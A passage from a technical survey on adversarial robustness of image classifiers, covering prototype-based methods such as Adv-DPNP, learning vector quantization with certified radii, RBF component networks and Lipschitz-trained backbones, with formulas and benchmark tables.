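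The drop in similarity under attack can help detect adversarial images. Nakka and Salzmann trained a detector on the distance between an image's features and the nearest class at every layer. On adversarially trained networks, separation improved the detector's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks adversarial images above clean ones, by about 20%. The attacker in this test did not try to evade the detector.

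### Whether comparing distances is itself a defense

Recent work has revived Yang and colleagues' suspicion that the final layer causes adversarial fragility. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the linear layer of a ResNet-34 with a classifier that picks the nearest class centre by Euclidean distance. Without adversarial training, the network kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under small perturbations that made the linear version's accuracy collapse.

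Wang explains this by how much a change $e$ in the feature vector $z$ alters a class score, relative to the score's size. With a class vector $w$, the relative changes are

$$\frac{|e\cdot w|}{|z\cdot w|}\ \text{ for a linear layer,}\qquad \text{at most}\ \frac{\|e\|}{\|z-w\|}\ \text{ for a distance}$$

In a high-dimensional space, $z$ and $w$ are often nearly perpendicular, which makes $z\cdot w$ small and the linear layer's relative change large. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the angle between a feature vector and the weights of a wrong class averaged 90.0°. Wang argues that distances, being less sensitive, are also worse at telling similar classes apart, so greater robustness again comes with lower accuracy.

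A class prediction depends on the difference between two scores, however, not on the relative change of either. For two class vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$\|z-w_1\|^2-\|z-w_2\|^2=-2\,z\cdot(w_1-w_2)+\|w_1\|^2-\|w_2\|^2$$

This is linear in $z$, so the boundary between the classes is flat, as Yang and colleagues noted for their network. A linear layer with suitable biases has the same boundary. Switching to distances therefore cannot move any image further from a wrong class if the features are fixed. Training with distances may produce better features, or the new scores may give the attack worse gradients. Wang's comparison used only APGD, which can greatly overestimate robustness when gradients are poor.

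Wang's final method mixes stored class centres with new ones computed from each batch, using the linear layer's predictions. A tiny change in the image can make these centres change abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect this. Wang therefore warns that standard attacks would give a false sense of security, and tests the method with images made to fool several substitute models, including the original linear classifier. Such transferred images also exposed the weakness of Nakka and Salzmann's VGG-16 network.

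### Class prototypes in adversarial training

Adv-DPNP (adversarial deep positive-negative prototypes) combines separation with full adversarial training. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, give each class a single learned vector $c_j$. It serves as the class's weight vector in the final layer and as an anchor for the features of its images. With $f(x)$ the feature vector of the whole image, the probability of class $j$ is

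$$p_j(x)=\frac{\exp\big(c_j\cdot f(x)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(c_k\cdot f(x)/\alpha\big)}$$

At the start of each epoch, the software rescales every class vector to length $\alpha=40$. While the lengths are equal, the class with the largest inner product is also the one whose vector is nearest to $f(x)$, so the network is a nearest-prototype classifier even though it never compares distances.

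The loss has three parts. For each image, clean or adversarial, one part combines cross-entropy with a pull towards the class vector:

$$L_{\text{pos}}(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{pos}}}{2}\|f(x)-c_y\|^2$$

Another part pushes each of the $M$ class vectors away from its nearest rival $c_j^{\text{neg}}$:

$$L_{\text{neg}}=-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_i\big|c_{j,i}-c^{\text{neg}}_{j,i}\big|^{1/2}$$

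The inner sum runs over the coordinates of the vectors. The square root makes the push strongest when two vectors are close. Because the class vectors have a fixed length, training cannot satisfy this loss by inflating them. The last part is a KL divergence like the one in TRADES, between the clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $\tilde x$. For $N$ images, the total is

$$\lambda_{\text{neg}}L_{\text{neg}}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L_{\text{pos}}(x_n,y_n)+L_{\text{pos}}(\tilde x_n,y_n)+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_n)\,\|\,p(\tilde x_n)\big)\Big]$$

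In each training step, PGD computes the adversarial images. The clean images update both the backbone and the class vectors, while the adversarial images update only the backbone. The class vectors therefore describe clean data, and the backbone learns to map perturbed images close to them. If adversarial images also updated the class vectors, a perturbed cat that resembles a dog might move the cat vector towards the dog class.

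Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with 10-step PGD at 8/255. Each batch takes about 12 forward and backward pairs by the count used for TRADES, one more than plain PGD training. They compared the method with TRADES, plain PGD training, MART (which gives extra weight to misclassified images), and AT-HE (which normalizes the features and class weights). They tested with 20-step PGD.

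| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 29.17% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 30.17% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 51.94% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 29.46% | 25.61% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 50.77% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 29.35% | 25.73% |
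| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 30.80% | 25.39% |

The gain is mainly in clean accuracy. On clean images, Adv-DPNP was 3.3 points more accurate than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, it led TRADES by only 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and both MART and AT-HE did slightly better than it on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each robust accuracy is about half a point, so the five adversarially trained networks have similar robustness. On clean images, Adv-DPNP was still less accurate than the ordinary network, by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100.

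It did somewhat better on disturbances not included in training. Under an $\ell_1$ attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% for MART, the next best. On images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, its accuracy averaged 76.7%, compared with 76.2% after PGD training.

These robustness figures are much better supported than Nakka and Salzmann's. Extending PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than a point, and using 20 random restarts lowered it by about half a point. An adaptive PGD that attacked the full training loss instead of cross-entropy left accuracy at 53.39%, almost the same as the 53.68% in the table. PGD also fooled the network on every image when the budget was large enough, as expected if the gradients are informative.

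### How much the distance between prototypes mattered

Adv-DPNP spreads the classes far apart. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between any two class vectors was 94.5°, compared with 74.1° for TRADES and 64.9° for PGD training. Ten vectors cannot all be more than 96.4° apart, so Adv-DPNP's separation is close to the maximum. On CIFAR-100, its smallest angle was 89.5°, against a limit of 90.6°.

Adv-DPNP's features also stayed more tightly grouped by class under attack. On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was 0.084 for Adv-DPNP, 0.161 for PGD training and 0.254 for TRADES.

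Compared with PGD training, Adv-DPNP increased the smallest angle by almost 30° on CIFAR-10 but raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only one percentage point. The ordinary network's smallest angle was 75.5°, wider than those of the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, yet its robust accuracy was zero. Wide angles don't help if a perturbation can move an image's features most of the way to another class. These results agree with Nakka and Salzmann's ablation, in which separation alone gave no robustness.

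The better clean accuracy may come from the wide angles, the pull towards the class vectors, or updating those vectors on clean images only. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not remove these elements one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) applies separation directly to image features. During training, it finds each adversarial image's nearest neighbours from other classes and removes the part of the image's feature vector that points in their direction, and it does the same for clean images. The method stores no prototypes that a user could inspect.

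### What a class vector explains

An Adv-DPNP prototype is a direction in feature space learned for an entire class. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, it has no source image, because Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues do not project it onto a training example, and it has no location in the picture. The explanation for a photograph of a cat would be that its features are nearest to the cat vector, which only restates the prediction.

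A developer could describe the class weight vectors of any linear classifier in the same way, but in Adv-DPNP the images of a class gather around their vector. In a small network with two-dimensional features, trained on MNIST, the digits formed compact clusters near the prototypes even under attack. This makes distances more meaningful, so a large distance to every class vector could indicate to a user that an image is unusual. A developer could also show the training images nearest to the class vector as typical members of the class, though these would not show which part of the new image mattered.

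An explanation attack has almost nothing to change here, because the nearest prototype is the predicted class and no perturbation can alter one without the other. The class vector gives no reason for the prediction that an attacker could corrupt, so this is not evidence of a robust explanation. If the software displayed the training images nearest to the input, an attacker could try to change those while keeping the class, but Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not test this.

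Their rule of updating prototypes only on clean images could still be useful in a network with part prototypes. If adversarial images don't move the prototypes, ProtoPNet's projection onto clean training patches might be less disruptive. Neither Nakka and Salzmann nor Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues tried this combination.

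## Nearest-prototype classifiers with certified robustness

Separation losses like those of Nakka and Salzmann have no proof of robustness. For a prototype classifier that has no backbone and compares images pixel by pixel, a short calculation provides one by showing how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction. But such classifiers have low accuracy on anything much harder than handwritten digits.

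### The classifier and its training rule

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more prototypes $w_k$ for each class and assigns an input $x$ to the class of the nearest prototype. If the prototypes are images, a user can compare the input with the nearest one and see where they differ. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the special case in which every training image is a prototype.

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, learns a smaller set of prototypes. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) does this by gradient descent. For a training image $x$, let $d^+$ be the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype of the right class, and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The loss is an increasing function of

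$$\mu(x)=\frac{d^+-d^-}{d^++d^-}$$

summed over the training images. The value of $\mu$ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is correct. Each update pulls the nearest right prototype towards the image, pushes the nearest wrong one away, and leaves the others where they are. Doubling every distance leaves $\mu$ unchanged, so training can't lower this loss by inflating the scale, as it could with a plain separation loss.

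### The hypothesis margin

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$ to a correctly classified image. Let $w^+$ be the nearest prototype of the right class and $w^-$ any prototype of a wrong class, and let $d$ now be the ordinary distance, not its square. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x+\delta,w^+)\le d(x,w^+)+r,\qquad d(x+\delta,w^-)\ge d(x,w^-)-r$$

The right prototype therefore stays nearer than every wrong one as long as

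$$r<\tfrac12\Big(\min_{\text{wrong}}d(x,w)-\min_{\text{right}}d(x,w)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the *hypothesis margin*. If an image is at distance 3 from its nearest right prototype and 7 from its nearest wrong one, the margin is half the difference, 2. After a perturbation of length 1.9, the right prototype is at most 4.9 away and every wrong one is at least 5.1 away, so the class stays the same. At length 2, both distances could be 5, so the class is no longer guaranteed. The margin is therefore a certified radius: no perturbation shorter than it can change the class, whatever attack produces it. Computing the margin takes only the distances that the classifier already uses.

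Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2002), in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, used margins to bound how well prototype classifiers generalize. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann turned the hypothesis margin into a robustness certificate in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020). They proved that this certificate is a tight lower bound on the size of a successful attack, measured with the same distance that the classifier uses. The result holds for a broad family of distances, including the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

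This radius protects the class but not necessarily the explanation. Suppose the right class has a second prototype at distance 3.4. By the same argument, the nearest prototype is guaranteed to stay the same only for perturbations shorter than 0.2, half the 0.4 difference between the two prototypes' distances. A perturbation of length 1 could therefore make the software show a different prototype, although the class is certified up to 2. The two radii are equal when each class has one prototype, but the radius for the explanation can be far smaller when each class has hundreds. Swapping two prototypes that look alike would hardly mislead anyone, however.

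### Three variants under attack

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested three kinds of LVQ on MNIST before these certificates were available. Besides GLVQ, they trained the following two variants:

- *Generalized matrix LVQ* (GMLVQ) multiplies the image and the prototypes by a learned matrix $\Omega$ before it measures the distance between them.
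- *Generalized tangent LVQ* (GTLVQ) replaces each prototype point with a flat 12-dimensional subspace, which can capture small variations such as a slant in the handwriting. The distance is the one from the image to the closest point of the subspace.

None of the LVQ models used adversarial training. For comparison, Saralajew and colleagues included a small ordinary convolutional network and the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. They ran nine kinds of attack on all 10,000 test images and counted an image as robust only if it survived every attack designed for the norm being tested.

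| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean | $\ell_2$, 1.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
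| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |

GTLVQ, and GLVQ with many prototypes, withstood $\ell_2$ attacks and changes to a few pixels better than either network. They had almost no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3, against which the adversarially trained network was much more robust. Training the LVQ models enlarges a Euclidean margin, and a perturbation that changes every pixel slightly can have a large Euclidean length.

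GMLVQ was the least robust model under almost every attack, although with one prototype per class it was more accurate than GLVQ on clean images. Its training enlarges the margin after multiplication by $\Omega$. If $\Omega$ can stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to $s$, the certified radius in pixel space is the margin divided by $s$, but the loss does not keep $s$ small relative to the margin. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that the matrix collapses many dimensions and strongly distorts others, which helps the model generalize but gives attackers a direction to exploit. GTLVQ also transforms the image, but with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a perturbation.

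Adding prototypes improved both clean accuracy and robustness for GLVQ and GTLVQ. GLVQ gained most, probably because many points can approximate the shape that one tangent subspace already describes in GTLVQ. For GMLVQ, robust accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks stayed at 3%.

Many of the perturbed images that fooled GLVQ and GTLVQ looked like a blend of two digits, so a person can see why the classifiers misread them. One attack, for instance, had to close the ring of a 9 to make GTLVQ misread a 4. The prototypes were not always legible, because training could move their pixel values outside the valid image range. Keeping the values in range lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

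### Exact radii

The hypothesis margin can greatly underestimate robustness. In the example with distances 3 and 7, if both prototypes lie in the same direction from the image, they are 4 apart and the point halfway between them is 5 from the image. The true radius is therefore 5, while the hypothesis margin is 2.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the positions of the prototypes to get larger radii. With Euclidean distance, the boundary between a right prototype $w_i$ and a wrong prototype $w_j$ is a flat hyperplane. The distance from $x$ to this hyperplane is

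$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\|x-w_j\|^2-\|x-w_i\|^2}{2\,\|w_i-w_j\|}=\frac{\|x-w_j\|-\|x-w_i\|}{2}\cdot\frac{\|x-w_j\|+\|x-w_i\|}{\|w_i-w_j\|}$$

For the nearest prototypes, the first factor on the right is the hypothesis margin. The second factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and equals 1 only when the image lies on the line segment between the two prototypes. In the example, the second factor is 10/4, which raises the radius from 2 to 5.

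With several right prototypes, an attacker who wants to make $w_j$ the nearest prototype must bring the image closer to $w_j$ than to all of them. The certified radius against $w_j$ is therefore the largest $\rho_{ij}$ over the right prototypes, and the overall radius is the smallest of these values over the wrong ones. This is still a lower bound, because the nearest point across one hyperplane may not be across the others. Voráček and Hein compute the exact radius by solving a quadratic program for each wrong prototype to find the nearest point across all the hyperplanes, and they use the lower bounds to skip most of the programs. Their MNIST classifier has 400 prototypes per digit, so each image has 3,600 wrong prototypes, but certifying an image took on average fewer than two programs and about half a second.

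They also exclude images with pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, which an attacker cannot use. On MNIST, the average radius was 0.39 by the hypothesis margin, 1.86 by the hyperplane formula, 1.96 with the pixel limits, and 1.99 by exact computation. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, the hypothesis margin had certified a GLVQ classifier on 34.4% of test images, but the classifier was in fact robust on 67.1%.

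The attack's norm can also differ from the classifier's distance. For a Euclidean classifier, certifying against an $\ell_\infty$ attack only requires replacing $\|w_i-w_j\|$ in the denominator with the $\ell_1$ norm, and certifying against an $\ell_1$ attack requires the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This simple substitution is special to Euclidean distance. For a classifier that measures distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, computing the exact radius is NP-hard, so Voráček and Hein use lower bounds.

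### Training on the certificate

The hyperplane bounds are fast enough to use in every training step. Voráček and Hein maximize the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho(x),\,R\big\}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the certified radius and $R$ a cap that keeps training from giving a few easy images a huge radius at the expense of the rest. For a misclassified image, $\rho(x)$ becomes a negative distance to the boundary, so the loss still provides a useful gradient. GLVQ divides by the sum of the distances, so its loss does not correspond directly to a radius.

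Training took a few hours on a laptop and used no adversarial images. These are the results on MNIST with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58. "Certified" is the share of test images with a proof of robustness, and "attacked" is the upper bound on robust accuracy, which for the neural networks comes from attacks.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the certificate | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
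| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Globally robust network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Network with local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% |

The prototypes had the highest certified accuracy, and the lower and upper bounds on their robust accuracy are equal because the radii are exact. The networks' true robust accuracy lies between their two bounds, so some networks may be more robust than the prototypes even though this can't be proven. Randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability, reached a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a budget of 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. At a budget of 2, the same smoothed network's certified accuracy was zero, compared with 56.1% for the prototypes.

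Neural networks do better than nearest-prototype classifiers against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At a budget of 0.3, prototypes that use $\ell_\infty$ distance had a certified accuracy of 78.7%, while the best networks reached about 93%. But 78.7% is still far above the 5% that the Euclidean GLVQ classifier kept under attack in 2019, so matching the classifier's distance to the expected attack helps.

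Pixel distances fail on colour photographs because two pictures of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. On CIFAR-10, the certified prototypes had an accuracy of 49.2% on clean images and 41.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, compared with 77.4% and 60.7% for a network with local Lipschitz bounds.

### Certificates in a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein therefore also tried LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that agrees better with human judgements of similarity. It passes both images through a fixed neural network, in this case AlexNet, and compares the outputs of several layers. At each location in a layer, the software scales the vector of channel values to length 1, so that only its direction counts. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all these vectors, weighted by the size of each layer, then

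$$d(x,y)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2$$

LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between embeddings, so the hyperplane formula applies unchanged. The prototypes are points in the embedding space, and the certified radius is an LPIPS distance. In AlexNet's embeddings, each location's vector has a fixed length and no negative values, so an attacker can't reach points that violate these constraints. Voráček and Hein use these constraints to enlarge the radius. They make the optimization non-convex, but a convex dual problem with one variable still gives a valid lower bound.

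On CIFAR-10, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. The certified figure is about four times the 9.8% accuracy measured under attack for a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained against LPIPS attacks in 2021, which had a clean accuracy of 71.6%. Under the attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, the prototype classifier's accuracy was 70.3%. The gap between this and its certified accuracy may arise partly because the proof also allows for embeddings that no real image produces.

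The prototypes have one advantage in this comparison because they classify in the same space in which LPIPS measures the attack, whereas the ResNet-50 has to learn its own features that stay stable under those attacks.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to ordinary pixel budgets. Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell to 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. These perturbations are nearly invisible to people, but they evidently move AlexNet's embedding further than the certified radius.

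The classifier is also harder to interpret. With pixel distances, the user can check the comparison by looking at the image and the prototype, since the distance is the sum of their squared pixel differences. A prototype in the embedding space may not correspond to any image. The software could show the training image with the nearest embedding, but the user would have to trust that closeness in AlexNet's embedding space means the two are alike. ProtoPNet's users face the same problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit it. The LPIPS certificate limits only changes of class, so it does not rule out such an attack on the prototype shown.

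### A prototype network built on radial basis functions

GLVQ needs separate prototypes for every class and decides by the single nearest one. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, keep a robustness proof while letting classes share prototypes and letting several contribute to a decision. They call the shared prototypes components. Their network measures how strongly an image matches component $w_k$ with a radial basis function (RBF), which depends only on distance:

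$$D_k(x)=\exp\big(-d(x,w_k)/\sigma_k\big)$$

The match is 1 when the image equals the component, and falls towards 0 with distance at a rate set by $\sigma_k$. The score of class $c$ is

$$p_c(x)=\sum_k b_{c,k}\Big[r_{c,k}\,D_k(x)+(1-r_{c,k})\big(1-D_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $b_{c,k}$ is the importance of component $k$ for class $c$, and the weights for each class sum to 1. The value $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that the component should be present. When $r_{c,k}$ is near 0, the component's absence counts as evidence for the class, which Saralajew and colleagues call negative reasoning. In a version for small patches of MNIST digits, the network recognized one style of 7 by its upper right corner and by the absence of circles, which would suggest a 9. For the style with a crossbar, it used a component that matched the cross.

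The network revises an earlier one, classification-by-components, whose explanations could contradict its predictions. The earlier network let some components contribute no evidence, and divided the evidence from the others by their total weight. If a class relied on one component that matched perfectly, its score was therefore 1 whether the component's weight was 0.9 (0.9/0.9) or 0.001 (0.001/0.001). The earlier network could assign full confidence to a prediction even when its explanation showed the only evidence as almost irrelevant. Because many different weights gave the same score, training also tended to settle on poor solutions. In one MNIST example, the network learned nearly identical reasoning for the digits 4, 5, 8 and 9, and could do little more than guess between them. The revised network requires the weights to sum to 1, which removes the freedom to rescale them without changing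 the score.

### Its guarantee and robustness loss

The proof for the shallow version, which works directly on pixels, again starts from the triangle inequality. A perturbation of length $r$ changes every distance by at most $r$, so it multiplies each match $D_k$ by a factor between $e^{-r/\sigma_k}$ and $e^{r/\sigma_k}$. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest $\sigma_k$ and write $z=r/\sigma_{\min}$. In the worst case, the gap between the right class $y$ and a wrong class $c$ is still at least

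$$C e^{-z}+B+A e^{z}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the weights and the matches for the clean image. They add up to the original gap, with $A\le0$ and $C\ge0$, so the bound shrinks as the perturbation grows. Setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation in $e^z$, and solving this for every wrong class and taking the smallest $r$ gives the certified radius.

If the network uses no negative reasoning, the result simplifies to

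$$r=\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2}\,\min_{c\ne y}\,\ln\frac{p_y(x)}{p_c(x)}$$

If $\sigma_{\min}=2$, the correct class is at 0.6 and the highest other class is at 0.2, the radius is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If each class relies on just one component and all the $\sigma_k$ are equal, the formula reduces to the hypothesis margin.

The first step of the proof also limits what an explanation attack can do. With $\sigma_k=2$, a perturbation of length 1 can multiply a match by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A component with a match of 0.10 can't rise above 0.165, so a perturbation of this size can't make an absent component look present. GLVQ lacks this protection because its nearest prototype can switch abruptly.

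The radius formula is negative for misclassified images, so it can be used directly as a loss. Saralajew and colleagues maximize it up to a cap of 1.58. The table compares networks with 20 components against GLVQ with two prototypes per class, on MNIST with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. All models use the plain Euclidean or tangent distance, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Classifier | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
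|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 79.5% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| Components, ordinary loss | 77.6% | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Components, robustness loss | 83.7% | 61.3% | 35.0% |
| GLVQ with tangent distance | 92.9% | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| Components with tangent distance, robustness loss | 89.8% | 73.7% | 29.3% |

The robustness loss appears to improve all three measures, but much of the gain may come from avoiding a training failure. With a separate $\sigma_k$ for each component, some components drifted away during ordinary training. When all components shared one $\sigma$, the ordinary loss gave 82.6% clean accuracy and 36.0% certified accuracy, about the same as the robustness loss (83.5% and 35.1%).

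Squared distances made the network more accurate but harder to certify. With the robustness loss, clean accuracy rose to 87.8% and certified accuracy fell to 15.2%, less than half of GLVQ's 32.3% in the same test. Ordinary training with squared distances gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack (68.1% against 62.8%) but only 0.2% certified accuracy. The proof for squared distances uses looser inequalities, so low certified accuracy here does not mean attacks succeed.

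The certified accuracy of 29.3% with tangent distance is lower than it needs to be, because the proof applies the triangle inequality twice, which halves the radius. Applying it once is enough, since the distance from an image to a subspace can never change by more than the image moves. This correction doubles every radius, so the 61.0% that Saralajew and colleagues certify at a budget of 0.5 also holds at a budget of 1, close to the 63.2% for GLVQ with the same distance.

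Making the network interpretable also reduced its accuracy. With squared distances and ordinary training, it reached 87.4% on clean digits, compared with 92.2% for an RBF network with unrestricted weights. The earlier classification-by-components network reached 81.8%.

### Accuracy with a backbone

For photographs, Saralajew and colleagues put the same kind of classifier on a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Its accuracy was 87.8% on CUB, 93.0% on Stanford Cars and 93.9% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, compared with 84.3%, 88.2% and 92.0% for PIP-Net with the same backbone. Saralajew and colleagues credit negative reasoning for the improvement, because without it the new classifier's accuracy on CUB fell to 28.6%. But PIP-Net reached 84.3% on CUB without negative reasoning, so the drop probably has more to do with forcing the weights to sum to 1.

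Saralajew and colleagues describe this deep version as only partially interpretable, since the backbone remains a black box. In one example, a component with no recognizable meaning contributed most to the score for "common raven" when the bird was a fish crow. A backbone also breaks the guarantee, because the proof would then limit changes in the features rather than in the pixels. Even that weaker guarantee does not cover the network with these accuracies, because it compares features by a normalized dot product instead of the exponential function the proof requires. They could not reliably train the exponential function on top of a deep backbone.

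## A Lipschitz-trained convolutional network under a prototype classifier

Nearest-prototype classifiers are more accurate on colour photographs with a convolutional backbone, but their proof of robustness no longer holds. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) try to restore the proof by training the backbone not to stretch small distances between images. The paper extends a shorter one from April 2026, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* by Khalid and Paaßen.

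### How a backbone breaks the guarantee

Let $\phi$ be a backbone that turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$. A GLVQ classifier on top compares this vector with the feature vectors of its prototypes, and its hypothesis margin gives a certified radius in feature space. If the margin is 0.06, every feature vector within 0.06 of $\phi(x)$ gets the same class as $\phi(x)$.

But the attacker changes pixels, not features. If the backbone can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of 1,000, a pixel change of length 0.00006 is enough to leave the safe region. Without a limit on this factor, even a large margin in feature space does not guarantee robustness to pixel changes.

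*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives an example using one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away in pixel space. A network built from layers that cannot stretch distances had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.34 by the tutorial's formula.

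The missing limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$, for which

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

### The composition theorem

Let $f$ be the classifier that assigns a class to each feature vector. Khan and colleagues' theorem has two conditions:

- $f$ gives the same class to every feature vector within $\epsilon$ of $\phi(x)$.
- $\phi$ satisfies the Lipschitz inequality between $x$ and every other image $y$.

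The whole network $f(\phi(\cdot))$ then gives the same class to every image within $\epsilon/L$ of $x$.

For the proof, take any image $y$ with $\|x-y\|\le\epsilon/L$. By the Lipschitz inequality,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\le L\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{L}=\epsilon$$

So $\phi(y)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $\phi(x)$, and $f$ gives both vectors the same class. The proof uses the inequality only for images within $\epsilon/L$ of $x$, so a bound that holds near $x$ is enough. The proof also works for any classifier with a known radius in feature space, including a linear layer.

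Khan and colleagues train for $L=0.032$. With the invented margin of 0.06, the radius in pixel space would be $0.06/0.032=1.875$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most $a$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\sqrt{784}\,a=28a$. The predicted class would stay the same under any change of up to $1.875/28\approx0.067$ per pixel, or about 17/255. These figures hold only if 0.032 is a true upper bound on the backbone's Lipschitz constant. If the backbone can scale some perturbation by a factor of 0.064, the guaranteed radius is half as large.

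A small $L$ does not make a network robust by itself, because scaling down all the features shrinks $L$ and the margin equally.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) already compared a margin with a Lipschitz bound. It certifies a network with a linear last layer if the score gap between the right class and each wrong class is at least the product of $L$, the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, and the length of the perturbation. It also turns this condition into a training loss.

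*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies the same division to prototypes. Its classifier handles classes not seen in training by averaging the feature vectors of a few labelled examples of each class into a prototype. The backbone outputs vectors of length 1, and the classifier uses the average of these vectors over many noisy copies of the image. For any such backbone, this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $\sigma=1$, the bound is 0.80.

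This gives a proven $L$ without any special training, but the software can only estimate the average by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. On CUB, certifying one photograph took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noise samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The paper's formula for the distance to the decision boundary mistakenly divides by the squared distance between two prototypes instead of the distance itself, which overstates the radius when the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

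### Training on noisy neighbours

Khan and colleagues do not prove a bound for their backbone. They train it to respect one, by checking each training image $x_i$ against a noisy copy $y_i$ of itself. The copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{Lip}}=\sum_i\max\big\{0,\;\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(y_i)\|^2-L^2\,\|x_i-y_i\|^2\big\}$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the distance between its feature vectors is less than $L$ times the distance between its images. On MNIST, where $\sigma$ is 0.1, a noisy copy lies about $0.1\times28=2.8$ away from the original. With $L=0.032$, its feature vector can move by about 0.09 without penalty. The software draws new noise for every batch, so over many epochs the loss covers many directions around each image.

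Training has two stages. The first trains the backbone and a linear layer jointly to minimize cross-entropy plus $\lambda L_{\text{Lip}}$, with $\lambda=10$. The second freezes the backbone and trains a new classifier on its features.

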